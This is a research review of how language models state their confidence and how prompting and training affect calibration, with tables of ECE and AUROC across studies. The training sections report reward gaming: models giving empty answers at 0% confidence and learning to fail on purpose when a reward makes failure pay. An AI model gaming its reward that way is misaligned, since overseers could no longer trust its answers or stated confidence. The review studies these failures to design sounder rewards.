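Honest confidence should match accuracy, be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and agree with the model's other signs of doubt. For example, if only one answer to a question can be right, a model that gives Rome 90% shouldn't give India 60% when asked about India separately. Those numbers add up to more than 100%, so at least one is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

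A model doesn't pass any of these tests just by lowering every confidence number. Suppose it gets 60% of a hard quiz right and always says 90%. Asking it to be modest might bring this down to 60%, which happens to match its accuracy. But if it also said 60% on an easy quiz where it gets 90% right, it would be 30 points underconfident. On both quizzes, its confidence wouldn't help anyone find the mistakes, because it would be the same for every answer.

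### A number alone

Showing the model its answer and asking only for a percentage takes the least computation. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested this on trivia questions with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model's percentages separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.791), but they differed from its actual accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average (ECE 0.310).

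Much of the early evidence comes from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which compared several ways of asking models for their confidence. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, on trivia and on school science questions.

| Request | Trivia | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and number in one reply | 0.068 | 0.234 |
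| Answer, then number in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 |
| Reasoning and answer, then number in a second turn | 0.110 | 0.323 |
| Two guesses, each with a number | 0.050 | 0.132 |
| Four guesses, each with a number | 0.054 | 0.065 |

Tian and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting didn't improve stated confidence. But their reasoning prompt also waited until a second turn to ask for a confidence number, and it did slightly better than the other two-turn prompt. The extra turn may have done more harm than the reasoning.

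Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, found a much larger difference in Qwen2.5-VL, a small model that answers questions about images. They asked the model to label each of its answers certain or uncertain. On one set of questions, the share of answers that were wrong but labelled certain was 13.5% when the model gave the answer and label together, and 67.1% when it added the label in a second turn. On another set, using a second turn did slightly better.

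Models may be overconfident partly because they favour answers that appear as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests this by putting the same answer either in the model's previous reply or in the user's message. Moving the answer to the user's message reduces overconfidence and requires no extra resources, so it is worth trying wherever the model gives its confidence in a separate turn.

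In 2023, asking for several guesses also improved some calibration scores, but for GPT-4 the extra guesses apparently lowered the confidence numbers without adding information. On the science questions, four guesses cut GPT-4's ECE from 0.201 to 0.056. But when the researchers rescaled the numbers to remove any general tendency to be too high or too low, the Brier score was worse with four guesses (0.185) than with one (0.165).

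Another early study, by Xiong and colleagues (2024), found that a model's separate replies can conflict. As Podolak and Verma (2025) recount in *Read Your Own Mind*, a model might give one answer with 100% confidence and then, on a second try, a different answer with 95%. Xiong and colleagues also combined agreement with stated confidence by giving more weight to repeated answers that came with higher confidence. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin tried this on trivia with four small models, both ECE and AUROC were worse than with agreement alone for all four.

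Since then, phrasing seems to have become less important. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 100 questions using two wordings of the request for a confidence number, and the answers to the two wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise found that larger models gave steadier confidence across different wordings. A steady number can still be wrong, and changing what the model does before it gives the number matters more than changing the wording.

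### Reasoning or explaining first

The older advice about chain of thought now looks out of date for reasoning models, whose stated confidence is often better than that of ordinary models. Kale (2026) made a separate comparison in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asking GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models for the probability that they would answer a question correctly and, after they answered, for the probability that they had.

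Asking models for their confidence after they answered usually gave better results than asking before, but the gains were modest except in mathematics. There, the two proprietary models' expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.29 to 0.21, and their AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.61 to 0.77. A plausible reason is that working through a problem can reveal how hard it is. But on logic questions, these two models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better when they gave it before answering. Asking first also takes much less computation, since it can identify questions to send elsewhere before the model tries to solve them.

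Podolak and Verma tested how much reasoning a model needs to give a useful confidence score. They gave 270 factual and mathematical questions to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, and told it to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned. They cut the reasoning off at a fixed number of tokens and added "Wait" if the model would have stopped sooner.

Without reasoning, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, AUROC reached 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Better answers can't explain the whole gain, because on factual questions about 220 tokens raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy only rose from 51% to 53%.

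The model's confidence had become a good way to find mistakes, but it was still too high. The model gave about 95% to right answers and 80% to wrong ones. Since 63% of its answers were right, its average confidence was about 89%, or 26 points too high.

Yoon and colleagues found that adding "Wait" didn't reliably help, which seems to conflict with Podolak and Verma's result. But Yoon's models had already reasoned at length, while Podolak and Verma's started with no reasoning. Most of the benefit may come from the first few hundred tokens of reasoning. For about the same number of tokens, disagreement among ten short answers predicted mistakes even better (0.88 against 0.72), though the answers themselves were less accurate.

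Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty and only summarises the alternatives in its reasoning. They showed the reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which predicted the mistakes almost as well as the stated confidence did. This shows that the reasoning contained enough information, but it doesn't rule out that the model had another source. Kale trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of the five open models, and these outperformed stated confidence even before the models had answered. On factual questions, the classifiers' AUROC was 0.11 higher.

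Explaining an answer is a different kind of reasoning, because the explanation may only justify an answer the model has already given. Ding and colleagues had models explain their answers before labeling them certain or uncertain. They tested Qwen2.5-VL on questions about images and its text-only counterpart, Qwen2.5, on written versions of the same questions.

| Request | Image model: wrong but certain | Text model: wrong but certain | Text model: marked uncertain |
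|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and verdict | 13.5% | 9.9% | 78.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | 13.9% | 30.4% | 44.8% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 8.2% | 24.7% | 53.6% |
| Threat of punishment | 20.8% | 1.8% | 95.6% |

Explaining made the image model more cautious and the text model much less cautious. The text model's accuracy rose only from 28.5% to 29.8%, so most of its new certainty was unjustified. This resembles the experiments in which people became surer of a claim after explaining it. A prompt that works on one model may therefore not work on a closely related one.

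However, some of the explanations may have come before the answers. On another set of questions, asking for explanations raised the image model's accuracy from 45.6% to 53.1%, and an explanation written after an answer could not have changed that answer. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of defending a choice, and nobody seems to have repeated it with percentages on a large current model.

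### Rating rival answers separately

A model with little information about a subject may treat any claim it is given as true. Wang and Stengel-Eskin call this suggestibility and correct the model's stated confidence for it.

Suppose a model gives its own answer 0.9. In separate conversations, someone asks it about two other answers that can't be right if the first one is, and if they can't both be right either, at most one of the three is true. The model gives the two rivals 0.6 and 0.3, so it has claimed 1.8 in total. Dividing by the total gives the original answer

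$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.6+0.3}=0.5$$

This works if suggestibility inflates all three numbers by about the same factor. A model that is accurate on the subject should reject the rivals, and then its confidence hardly changes.

The model itself generates the rival answers. The software either follows several likely answers at once, instead of only the most likely one, or asks the model for a list. It should then ask about each answer separately, as students did when they rated both options in the finance quiz. If the answers appeared together, the model could just adjust the numbers to add up to 1, which would hide the conflict.

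Real rivals often overlap, so the method gives each one a weight. If $f(c)$ is the model's confidence in claim $c$, and $c_0$ is its own answer, the corrected confidence is

$$\frac{f(c_0)}{\beta},\qquad \beta=\max\Bigl(1,\;f(c_0)+\sum_{c}f(c)\,w_{\text{unique}}(c)\,w_{\text{contra}}(c)\Bigr)$$

Both weights come from a small language model that judges whether one statement implies or contradicts another. If the rival with 0.6 appears twice in different words, each copy has a $w_{\text{unique}}$ of about 0.5, so together they still add about 0.6. A rival compatible with the answer has a $w_{\text{contra}}$ near 0 and adds almost nothing. Taking the maximum with 1 prevents the method from raising confidence when the total is small.

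One trivia question was about what a character in the James Bond film *The Living Daylights* kept in her cello case. Qwen3-8B answered "A gun" with a confidence of 1.00, but it also gave 1.00 to a bomb and to a stash of drugs. It gave 0.99 to a jar of pickles and 1.00 to a jar of pickled gherkins, each of which received about half weight. Dividing 1.00 by the weighted total of 5.91 reduced the confidence in "A gun" to 0.17. The official answer was a machine gun, so "A gun" was arguably right, but 0.17 better reflects the model's limited knowledge.

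The full method, DINCO, averages this number with agreement among sampled answers. If the corrected confidence is 0.5 and five of six answers match, the result is about 0.67. The next table gives ECE, then AUROC. Some rows use the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct, which requires access to token probabilities.

| Model, questions and type of confidence | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, averaged with agreement | Agreement alone |
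|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trivia, percentage | 0.310 / 0.791 | 0.232 / 0.870 | 0.117 / 0.857 | 0.236 / 0.785 |
| GPT-4.1, obscure facts, probability of "Yes" | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.089 / 0.786 | 0.220 / 0.750 |
| GPT-4.1, obscure facts, percentage | not reported | 0.213 / 0.607 | 0.161 / 0.605 | 0.220 / 0.750 |

The correction improved both AUROC and ECE in the first two rows, so it did more than lower every confidence score. How readily the models accepted rival answers gave some indication of which of their own answers were wrong.

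The last row shows the method's main weakness. Given only percentages and a list of rivals, it separated GPT-4.1's right answers from its wrong ones much less well than plain agreement did. The correction also needs the weights. For Qwen3-8B's probability of "Yes", it cut ECE from 0.240 to 0.171 with the weights but raised it to 0.358 without them. Averaging with agreement can make calibration worse, as it did for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, where ECE rose from 0.084 to 0.177.

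In these tests, DINCO used five rival answers and five sampled answers, which took about 32% more computation than ten samples alone. That is reasonable for short factual answers. For Qwen3-8B, agreement among even 100 samples was less well calibrated than DINCO.

### Dividing 100% among the answers

A model can also give probabilities for several answers in one reply. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, told models to reason step by step, list possible answers and give each a probability, adding up to 1. On open-ended questions, the list had to include "None of the above" to cover anything the model hadn't thought of. They compared this with reasoning followed by one number, and with reasoning followed by two guesses and a number for each. The table shows GPT-4.1's ECE, then its AUROC.

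| Questions (approximate share right) | One number | Two guesses | Probability for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam (94%) | 0.053 / 0.679 | 0.041 / 0.822 | 0.073 / 0.812 |
| Mixed university subjects (80%) | 0.172 / 0.715 | 0.092 / 0.798 | 0.045 / 0.812 |
| Expert medical exam (40%) | 0.564 / 0.551 | 0.402 / 0.583 | 0.290 / 0.656 |
| Facts that need several steps (68%) | 0.290 / 0.728 | 0.206 / 0.755 | 0.170 / 0.772 |
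| Clinical cases (65%) | 0.263 / 0.629 | 0.165 / 0.654 | 0.030 / 0.663 |

Spreading probability over the answers gave the lowest ECE on every set except the easy medical exam. On that exam, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini also had a higher ECE with the full distribution than with a single number. Part of the benefit elsewhere therefore probably comes from generally lowering confidence, which helps on hard questions and hurts on easy ones. But for GPT-4.1, the full distribution also gave a higher AUROC than a single number on all five sets, which a general lowering of confidence can't do.

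Without the rule that probabilities must add up to 1, GPT-4.1's average ECE on the multiple-choice sets rose from 0.136 to 0.223. It fell to 0.109 when the researchers then divided those probabilities by their total. Simple arithmetic therefore accounts for much of the improvement in calibration.

These results seem to contradict Hu and Simmons, who found that people became more confident in their predictions after filling in a belief distribution, but the two studies measured confidence differently. Hu and Simmons asked everyone for a separate confidence rating afterwards, while Wang and colleagues took the model's confidence from the distribution itself. A model that puts 60% on an answer in a list might still give 90% if then asked about that answer alone. Asking the model for a separate rating after the distribution would settle whether the findings conflict and show whether its two numbers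 match.

The method suits questions with a few plausible answers. On olympiad mathematics, it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small model, from 73.4% to 67.0% and raised its ECE from 0.239 to 0.305. A calculation usually leads to one result, and generating alternatives may interfere with finding it. The method may also help newer reasoning models less. GPT-5-mini's average ECE fell from 0.154 to 0.104, but its AUROC rose only from 0.760 to 0.778.

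Each reply is longer than one that gives a single number, but when the researchers combined repeated replies on the university questions, the method matched the strongest alternative's best Brier score with just over a sixth of the computation. *Think Twice Before Trusting* (2024) had earlier gone further by making models justify each candidate before rating them all together. This is similar to having students explain both options in the finance quiz, but it adds a step for every answer.

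### Asking for reasons against the answer

Psychologists have long asked people why they might be wrong, and Michael and colleagues suggest trying this on models. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most direct tests in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of each model then read the finished code and estimated the chance that it worked. One version of the prompt asked it to review the code, and another told it to look for bugs first.

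| Model (share of tasks solved) | Average estimate, ordinary review | AUROC, review → bug search | Drop in confidence, working code | Drop in confidence, faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex (35%) | 73% | 0.58 → 0.55 | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 77% | 0.51 → 0.57 | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 61% | 0.55 → 0.64 | 8 points | 16 points |

Looking for bugs reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The last two columns show whether this came from better judgement or a general lowering of confidence. GPT's confidence fell by almost the same amount whether the code worked or not, so the bug search didn't help it distinguish working code from faulty code. Rescaling its ordinary estimates would have reduced ECE further, to 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on faulty code, which suggests that they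 found real problems, but with only 100 tasks neither difference was statistically significant.

In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of working because it followed the pattern of the surrounding code. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the new information. The change failed. Looking for bugs costs $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

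The same study shows that a model can become more doubtful without getting better at predicting which tasks it will solve. The study also collected estimates while the models were still working. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its success rate. It fell slightly more on tasks that Claude went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points), and AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52.

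Estimates made before any work began had a slightly higher AUROC than ordinary reviews for all three models. Kale found the opposite in mathematics. The differences are small and could be due to chance. If they are real, one reason may be that plausible code reassures a reviewer who can't run it, whereas solving a mathematics problem exposes its difficulties. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that prompted confidence was useful for ranking agents' work but too high to read as a probability.

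Considering contrary reasons also helped only partly in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025). Models normally became 10 to 11 points surer of winning during a debate. With a prompt to consider why their opponent could win, they became only 3 points surer, going from 67% to 70%. Since only one side can win, their confidence should have averaged 50%.

Simply telling a model that its answer seems wrong is much cruder, because it gives the model no reason for doubt. Ding and colleagues wrote "I don't think your answer is right" before asking models to judge their own answers. LLaVA-1.5, one of the small image models they tested, then rejected every answer it had given. DeepSeek-VL2 seems to have done much the same on one set of questions. Its judgments were correct 19.9% of the time without the challenge and 80.1% with it. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model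 had approved every answer without the challenge and rejected every answer with it.

That looks like a great improvement only because most of the answers were wrong. On an easy set, the same behaviour would have looked very bad. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) supports the idea that models overreact to disagreement. When a model couldn't see its earlier answer, advice against that answer affected its confidence more than twice as strongly as advice in favour. Challenging a model therefore measures both how much it knows and how easily it gives way.

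### Threatening a penalty

Ding and colleagues also warned models that they would "be punished" for calling a wrong answer certain. After this warning, the text model marked 95.6% of its answers uncertain, including most of the right ones (see the table of verdicts). The image model became more likely to call wrong answers certain.

The text model responded sensibly to a bad rule. The threat includes no penalty for doubting a right answer, so a model can avoid all punishment by never being certain. The Brier score does penalize doubt about right answers.

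A better version states the whole scoring rule and allows the model to decline. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes adding a confidence target $t$ to test questions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

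which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. For a target of 75%, the penalty should be 3. The original paper prints 2, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out, and with that penalty it would pay to answer at anything above 67%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tried penalties as large as 100 points on frontier models, which would make an answer worthwhile only above 99%.

Such a rule gives the model a reason to decline, but as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, it doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. The rule may be most useful for testing whether stated confidence agrees with behaviour. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varies the penalty and also asks for a confidence level. A model that is 70% confident should answer when a mistake loses 1 point and decline when it loses 4,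 but it should report 70% both times. If the reported confidence changes with the penalty, it is partly a response to the incentive.

### Which method to use

The studies used different models and questions, so their figures can't be used to rank all the methods. Anyone who can use a model's past results to correct its stated confidence should choose a method mainly for how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Without such results, calibration matters more, and the methods best supported by evidence are those that make a model consider rival answers.

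| Way of asking | Cost | Evidence | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number alone | A few tokens | Several studies; usually too high, and often near the maximum in small models | Rough sorting of many answers, after correction against past results |
| Reasoning, then a number | One full solution | Several studies, including current large models; clearest gain over asking beforehand in mathematics | Problems the model has to work out |
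| Answer, explanation, then a verdict | One short explanation | **One study, small models**; opposite effects in two related models | None established |
| Fixed amount of reasoning, then a number | A few hundred tokens or more | **One study, one 32-billion-parameter model**; separates answers well but remains too high | Finding doubtful factual answers |
| Rivals rated separately, then corrected | About ten calls | **One study**, mostly small models but also GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash; weaker without token probabilities | Short factual answers |
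| Probability for every answer | One longer reply | **One study**, small and large models; poor results in olympiad mathematics come from **one small model** | Hard questions with a few plausible answers |
| Search for faults, then a number | About twice an ordinary review | **One study of 100 tasks**, three large models; real signal in perhaps two | Checking work before accepting it |
| "I don't think your answer is right" | One extra turn | **One study, small image models**; can make a model reject everything | Testing how easily a model gives way |
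| Threat of punishment for false certainty | One sentence | **One study, mostly small models**; inconsistent effects | None; state a full scoring rule if the model may decline |

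## Can training make a model's confidence after reasoning honest?

Prompting can only draw on what a model has already learned about its own mistakes. Developers can also train the model by rewarding it when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Whether this works depends on exactly what they reward.

### Why rewarding right answers isn't enough

The usual training for reasoning models gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. On the question about the Sabines, "Rome" earns the point even if it was a guess, and "India" earns nothing even if the model expressed doubt. So this training doesn't push stated confidence towards the true chance of being right. It also encourages guessing, because a guess might earn the point and "I don't know" always earns 0.

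When Finlay and colleagues trained two models on mathematics this way, accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.9% in the smaller model and from 75.1% to 83.3% in the larger one. But the AUROC of their stated confidence fell from 0.644 to 0.502 in the smaller model and from 0.609 to 0.528 in the larger, so their confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) likewise concludes that rewarding correctness doesn't produce calibration, which needs its own training.

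### Deriving a better reward

Let $p$ be the stated confidence, $q$ the chance that the answer is right, and $c$ the outcome, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Suppose the reward is $1-(p-c)^2$, which is 1 minus the Brier score of that answer. Because the expected Brier score is lowest at $p=q$, the expected reward is highest there:

$$1-q(1-q)-(p-q)^2$$

A model with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns most by saying 60%.

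This reward can also favor wrong answers. A model that reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time scores 0.76 on average, while a nonsense answer with 0% confidence always scores 1. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the calibration reward alone, and it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy was zero, but its ECE and Brier score were perfect.

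The remedy is to add back the point for a right answer. Without the constant 1, which makes no difference to training, the reward becomes

$$c-(p-c)^2=\begin{cases}2p-p^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -p^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

and its expected value is

$$q(2p-p^2)-(1-q)p^2=q^2-(p-q)^2$$

The best confidence is still $p=q$, but stating it now earns $q^2$ on average, which rises with the chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, saying 60% earns 0.36 on average and saying 90% earns 0.27, while deliberately answering wrong and saying 0% earns 0. Damani and colleagues use the first form of the reward, and Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) use the second, equivalent form in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*.

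The balance between the reward for being right and the reward for calibration matters. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards give a model no reason to fail on purpose. If the calibration part counts double, an honest answer earns $2q^2-q$ on average, where $q$ is the chance of being right. This is negative whenever $q$ is below one half, so the model would do better to fail on purpose at every question it would probably get wrong. A logarithmic score causes a similar problem because its penalties have no upper limit. With a one-point bonus for being right, the model does better by failing on purpose whenever its chance of success is below about 65%.

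Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a small guessing game. A model had to predict which of five options would come up next after seeing at most five earlier draws, and it could also give an invalid answer. When trained with the logarithmic reward, the model gave the invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, whereas with the Brier reward it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. The logarithmic reward did not have this effect on ordinary factual questions, but Tan and colleagues later found that models can learn to fail selectively on practical datasets too.

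Rewards with the same optimum can still produce models that err in different directions. Some rewards penalize slight overconfidence more than slight underconfidence, and others do the reverse. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, models tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty.

### What the combined reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without the evidence. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence in the answer. In a separate run, they trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. The "other tasks" in the table are question sets that the model hadn't trained on.

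| Training | Trained task: share right | ECE | AUROC | Other tasks: share right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics: before | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
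| Reward for right answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Combined reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The combined reward barely reduced accuracy on the trained tasks, and it improved calibration and discrimination on all tasks. Damani and colleagues also write that ordinary training harms calibration. Their results support this for tasks the model wasn't trained on, but on the trained tasks expected calibration error (ECE) fell, because the model's stated confidence stayed near 100% while more of its answers became right.

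One test question asked who won an oceanography award in 2018. The model trained only for right answers gave a wrong name with 100% confidence. The model trained with the combined reward also gave a wrong name, but it noted that this person wasn't well known in the field and gave 25% confidence.

That note is a contradicting reason, and the researchers tested how much such analysis contributed. Asking the ordinarily trained model for an analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis and 0.03 when it wrote one, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The difference of 0.06 may overstate the value of the analysis, since this model had always written one in training and might have learned to do without it if trained to skip it.

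A second test suggests that the analysis makes evidence already in the solution easier to use. The researchers trained separate models to read the written solutions and predict which answers were right. Small models did better when the text included an analysis, but models with 7 billion parameters did about equally well with or without it.

### Separate targets before and after reasoning

In CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues at the AI company Cohere train a model to state its confidence once before it reasons and again after it answers. The two numbers estimate different things, so each has its own training target.

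Suppose the model attempts a problem 32 times and succeeds in 8. The target for the first number is 0.25 in every attempt. The target for the second is 1 in the 8 successful attempts and 0 in the other 24. If $s$ is the share of successful attempts, each attempt earns

$$c+f+\bigl[1-(p_{\text{before}}-s)^2\bigr]+\bigl[1-(p_{\text{after}}-c)^2\bigr]$$

where $f$ is 1 if the reply has the right format.

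Training the first number on each attempt's outcome wouldn't change its optimum, since the outcomes also average 0.25, but it would make the training signal noisier. Using 0.25 as the target after reasoning in every attempt would be a more serious mistake, because training wouldn't reward the model for being more confident in a sound solution than in one full of errors.

The first number is hard to train alongside everything else. Training compares attempts at the same question, and all of them share the target $s$. If the model states nearly the same first number each time, the rewards for that number hardly differ, so the model learns little from them. Finlay and colleagues therefore began with a stage that rewarded only the first number and the format. This stage took 400 of the 500 training steps for the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 for the 30-billion-parameter model.

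They compared the second number with the confidence of models trained to state only one. In the table, the figure before each arrow is the best result among those models on that measure, and the figure after it is CALIBER's.

| Questions | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (trained) | 0.059 → 0.028 | 0.793 → 0.806 | 0.023 → 0.022 | 0.811 → 0.797 |
| GPQA, difficult science | 0.127 → 0.093 | 0.622 → 0.585 | 0.090 → 0.025 | 0.733 → 0.731 |
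| TriviaQA | 0.121 → 0.082 | 0.840 → 0.809 | 0.119 → 0.111 | 0.868 → 0.857 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 0.464 → 0.296 | 0.669 → 0.669 | 0.374 → 0.399 | 0.683 → 0.673 |

On mathematics, CALIBER cut the smaller model's ECE by 52.5%. For the larger model the difference was negligible, and the rival with an ECE of 0.023 gave nearly the same confidence to every answer. Overall, CALIBER improved calibration in seven of eight comparisons but discrimination in only one. These comparisons are demanding because the best rival changes from one to the next, and no rival beat CALIBER on both measures for the same questions. However, the researchers chose which version of each model to report by its results on the same mathematics questions, which probably makes all the mathematics figures look slightly better than they should.

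The closest comparison to a test of the first number is between CALIBER and the combined reward of Damani and colleagues, which uses the same target after reasoning. In the smaller model, CALIBER gave a lower ECE on mathematics than the combined reward (0.028 versus 0.092) and a higher AUROC (0.806 versus 0.753). In the larger model, it gave a slightly lower ECE (0.022 versus 0.029) and a slightly lower AUROC. The extra training stage could also have contributed to these differences.

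Finlay and colleagues then swapped the two targets. On the new question sets, the original pairing always had the lower ECE. On mathematics, the swapped version was slightly better calibrated in the smaller model (0.024 against 0.028) and much worse in the larger one (0.087 against 0.022). The larger model's result may partly reflect a difference in training schedule, because they describe a first stage of 400 steps for the swapped version, which matches CALIBER's schedule only for the smaller model.

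### What changes between the two numbers

The change in a model's confidence from before an attempt to after it can show what the model learned from the attempt. One problem asked how many ways there are to join 20 points on a circle with 10 chords that don't cross. The smaller model began at 30% confidence, recognised a standard counting formula, checked that its conditions held, and ended at 70% with the right answer. Another problem said that one person's flu had spread to 196 people after two rounds and asked how many people each person infected per round. The model began at 80%, set up the wrong equation and got about 13.5, although the answer had to be a whole number. It guessed 14, when the right answer was 13, and its confidence dropped to 30%.

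| Model and questions | Right answers, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 0.785 → 0.835 | 0.626 → 0.545 |
| 30B, mathematics | 0.936 → 0.868 | 0.912 → 0.646 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.429 → 0.468 | 0.372 → 0.339 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.878 → 0.534 | 0.876 → 0.443 |

For both models and all four question sets, confidence rose more, or fell less, when the answer was right than when it was wrong, so reasoning made these models' stated confidence more informative.

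The larger model's confidence before reasoning was much less well calibrated. On SimpleQA it averaged 88%, although the model got only 5% of the questions right. Even on mathematics, it averaged about 93%, which was 11 points above the model's accuracy. Much of the later fall in confidence therefore corrected a poor first estimate. The published calibration scores cover only confidence after reasoning, so they don't show this initial overconfidence.

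### Training on confidence alone

Training a model to state its confidence can also change how it reasons. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) had two small models answer a set of school mathematics problems ten times each. They then trained the models to answer each problem and state the share of right answers as their confidence, without using rewards or examples of good reasoning.

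On new problems of the same kind, the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B fell from 0.207 to 0.057, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81. Self-checking phrases such as "let me double-check" appeared in 20% of its responses, up from under 1.5%. They were most common in low-confidence responses, which were also the longest. Accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%, and from 41.2% to 56.6% on a harder set that it hadn't trained on.

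The researchers repeated the training with random labels. ECE still fell to about 0.11, two-thirds of the improvement from accurate labels, probably because even random labels stop a model from always giving high numbers. But responses grew by only about 13 tokens on average, compared with 62 for accurate labels, so accurate labels seem to have caused most of the extra reasoning. It is unclear why, since the training adjusted the model only to predict the label, and some uncertain responses fell into long, repetitive loops.

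Llama's confidence was about equally well calibrated whether the researchers asked for it before or after the reasoning. That makes sense, because every attempt at a problem had the same label. The labels trained Llama to estimate how hard a problem was, but not to judge the particular solution.

### Where the confident errors go

Guo and colleagues used the combined reward to train Llama 3 8B and looked at how its mistakes changed on 2,500 factual questions.

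| Confidence in a wrong answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.7 | 3.8% | 31.0% |
| Above 0.3, up to 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 or below | 7.4% | 65.0% |

In the main evaluation, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy hardly changed. Part of this improvement came from a general drop in confidence, from an average of 87% to 40%. But the model's confidence also became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Before training, confidence was about 9 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and after training the gap was 16 to 36 points, depending on the question set.

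The low overall ECE hides errors in opposite directions. The trained model was much too unsure on TriviaQA, where it got 68% of questions right with an average confidence of about 48%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires combining several facts, it got only 28% right but had an average confidence of about 44%, which was much too high.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to mark doubtful steps while it was still reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without a mark and 3.5 with one, while a wrong answer earned −2 without a mark and 0 with one. A mark therefore raises the expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57%. After training, 76% of responses with wrong answers contained marks, up from 39%. But their figures imply that the share of responses with right answers that contained marks also rose, from about 8% to 36%. Much of the change therefore came from the model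 expressing doubt more readily, whether its answer was right or wrong.

### Why confidence stays on a few values

Training on a calibration reward can only improve numbers that the model actually tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three recent models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. If a model states the value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push that training gives to that value is

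$$\pi_i(u_i-J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating it and $J$ is the average reward. A model that says "20%" once in a thousand responses gets hardly any push towards it, even on questions where 20% would be right.

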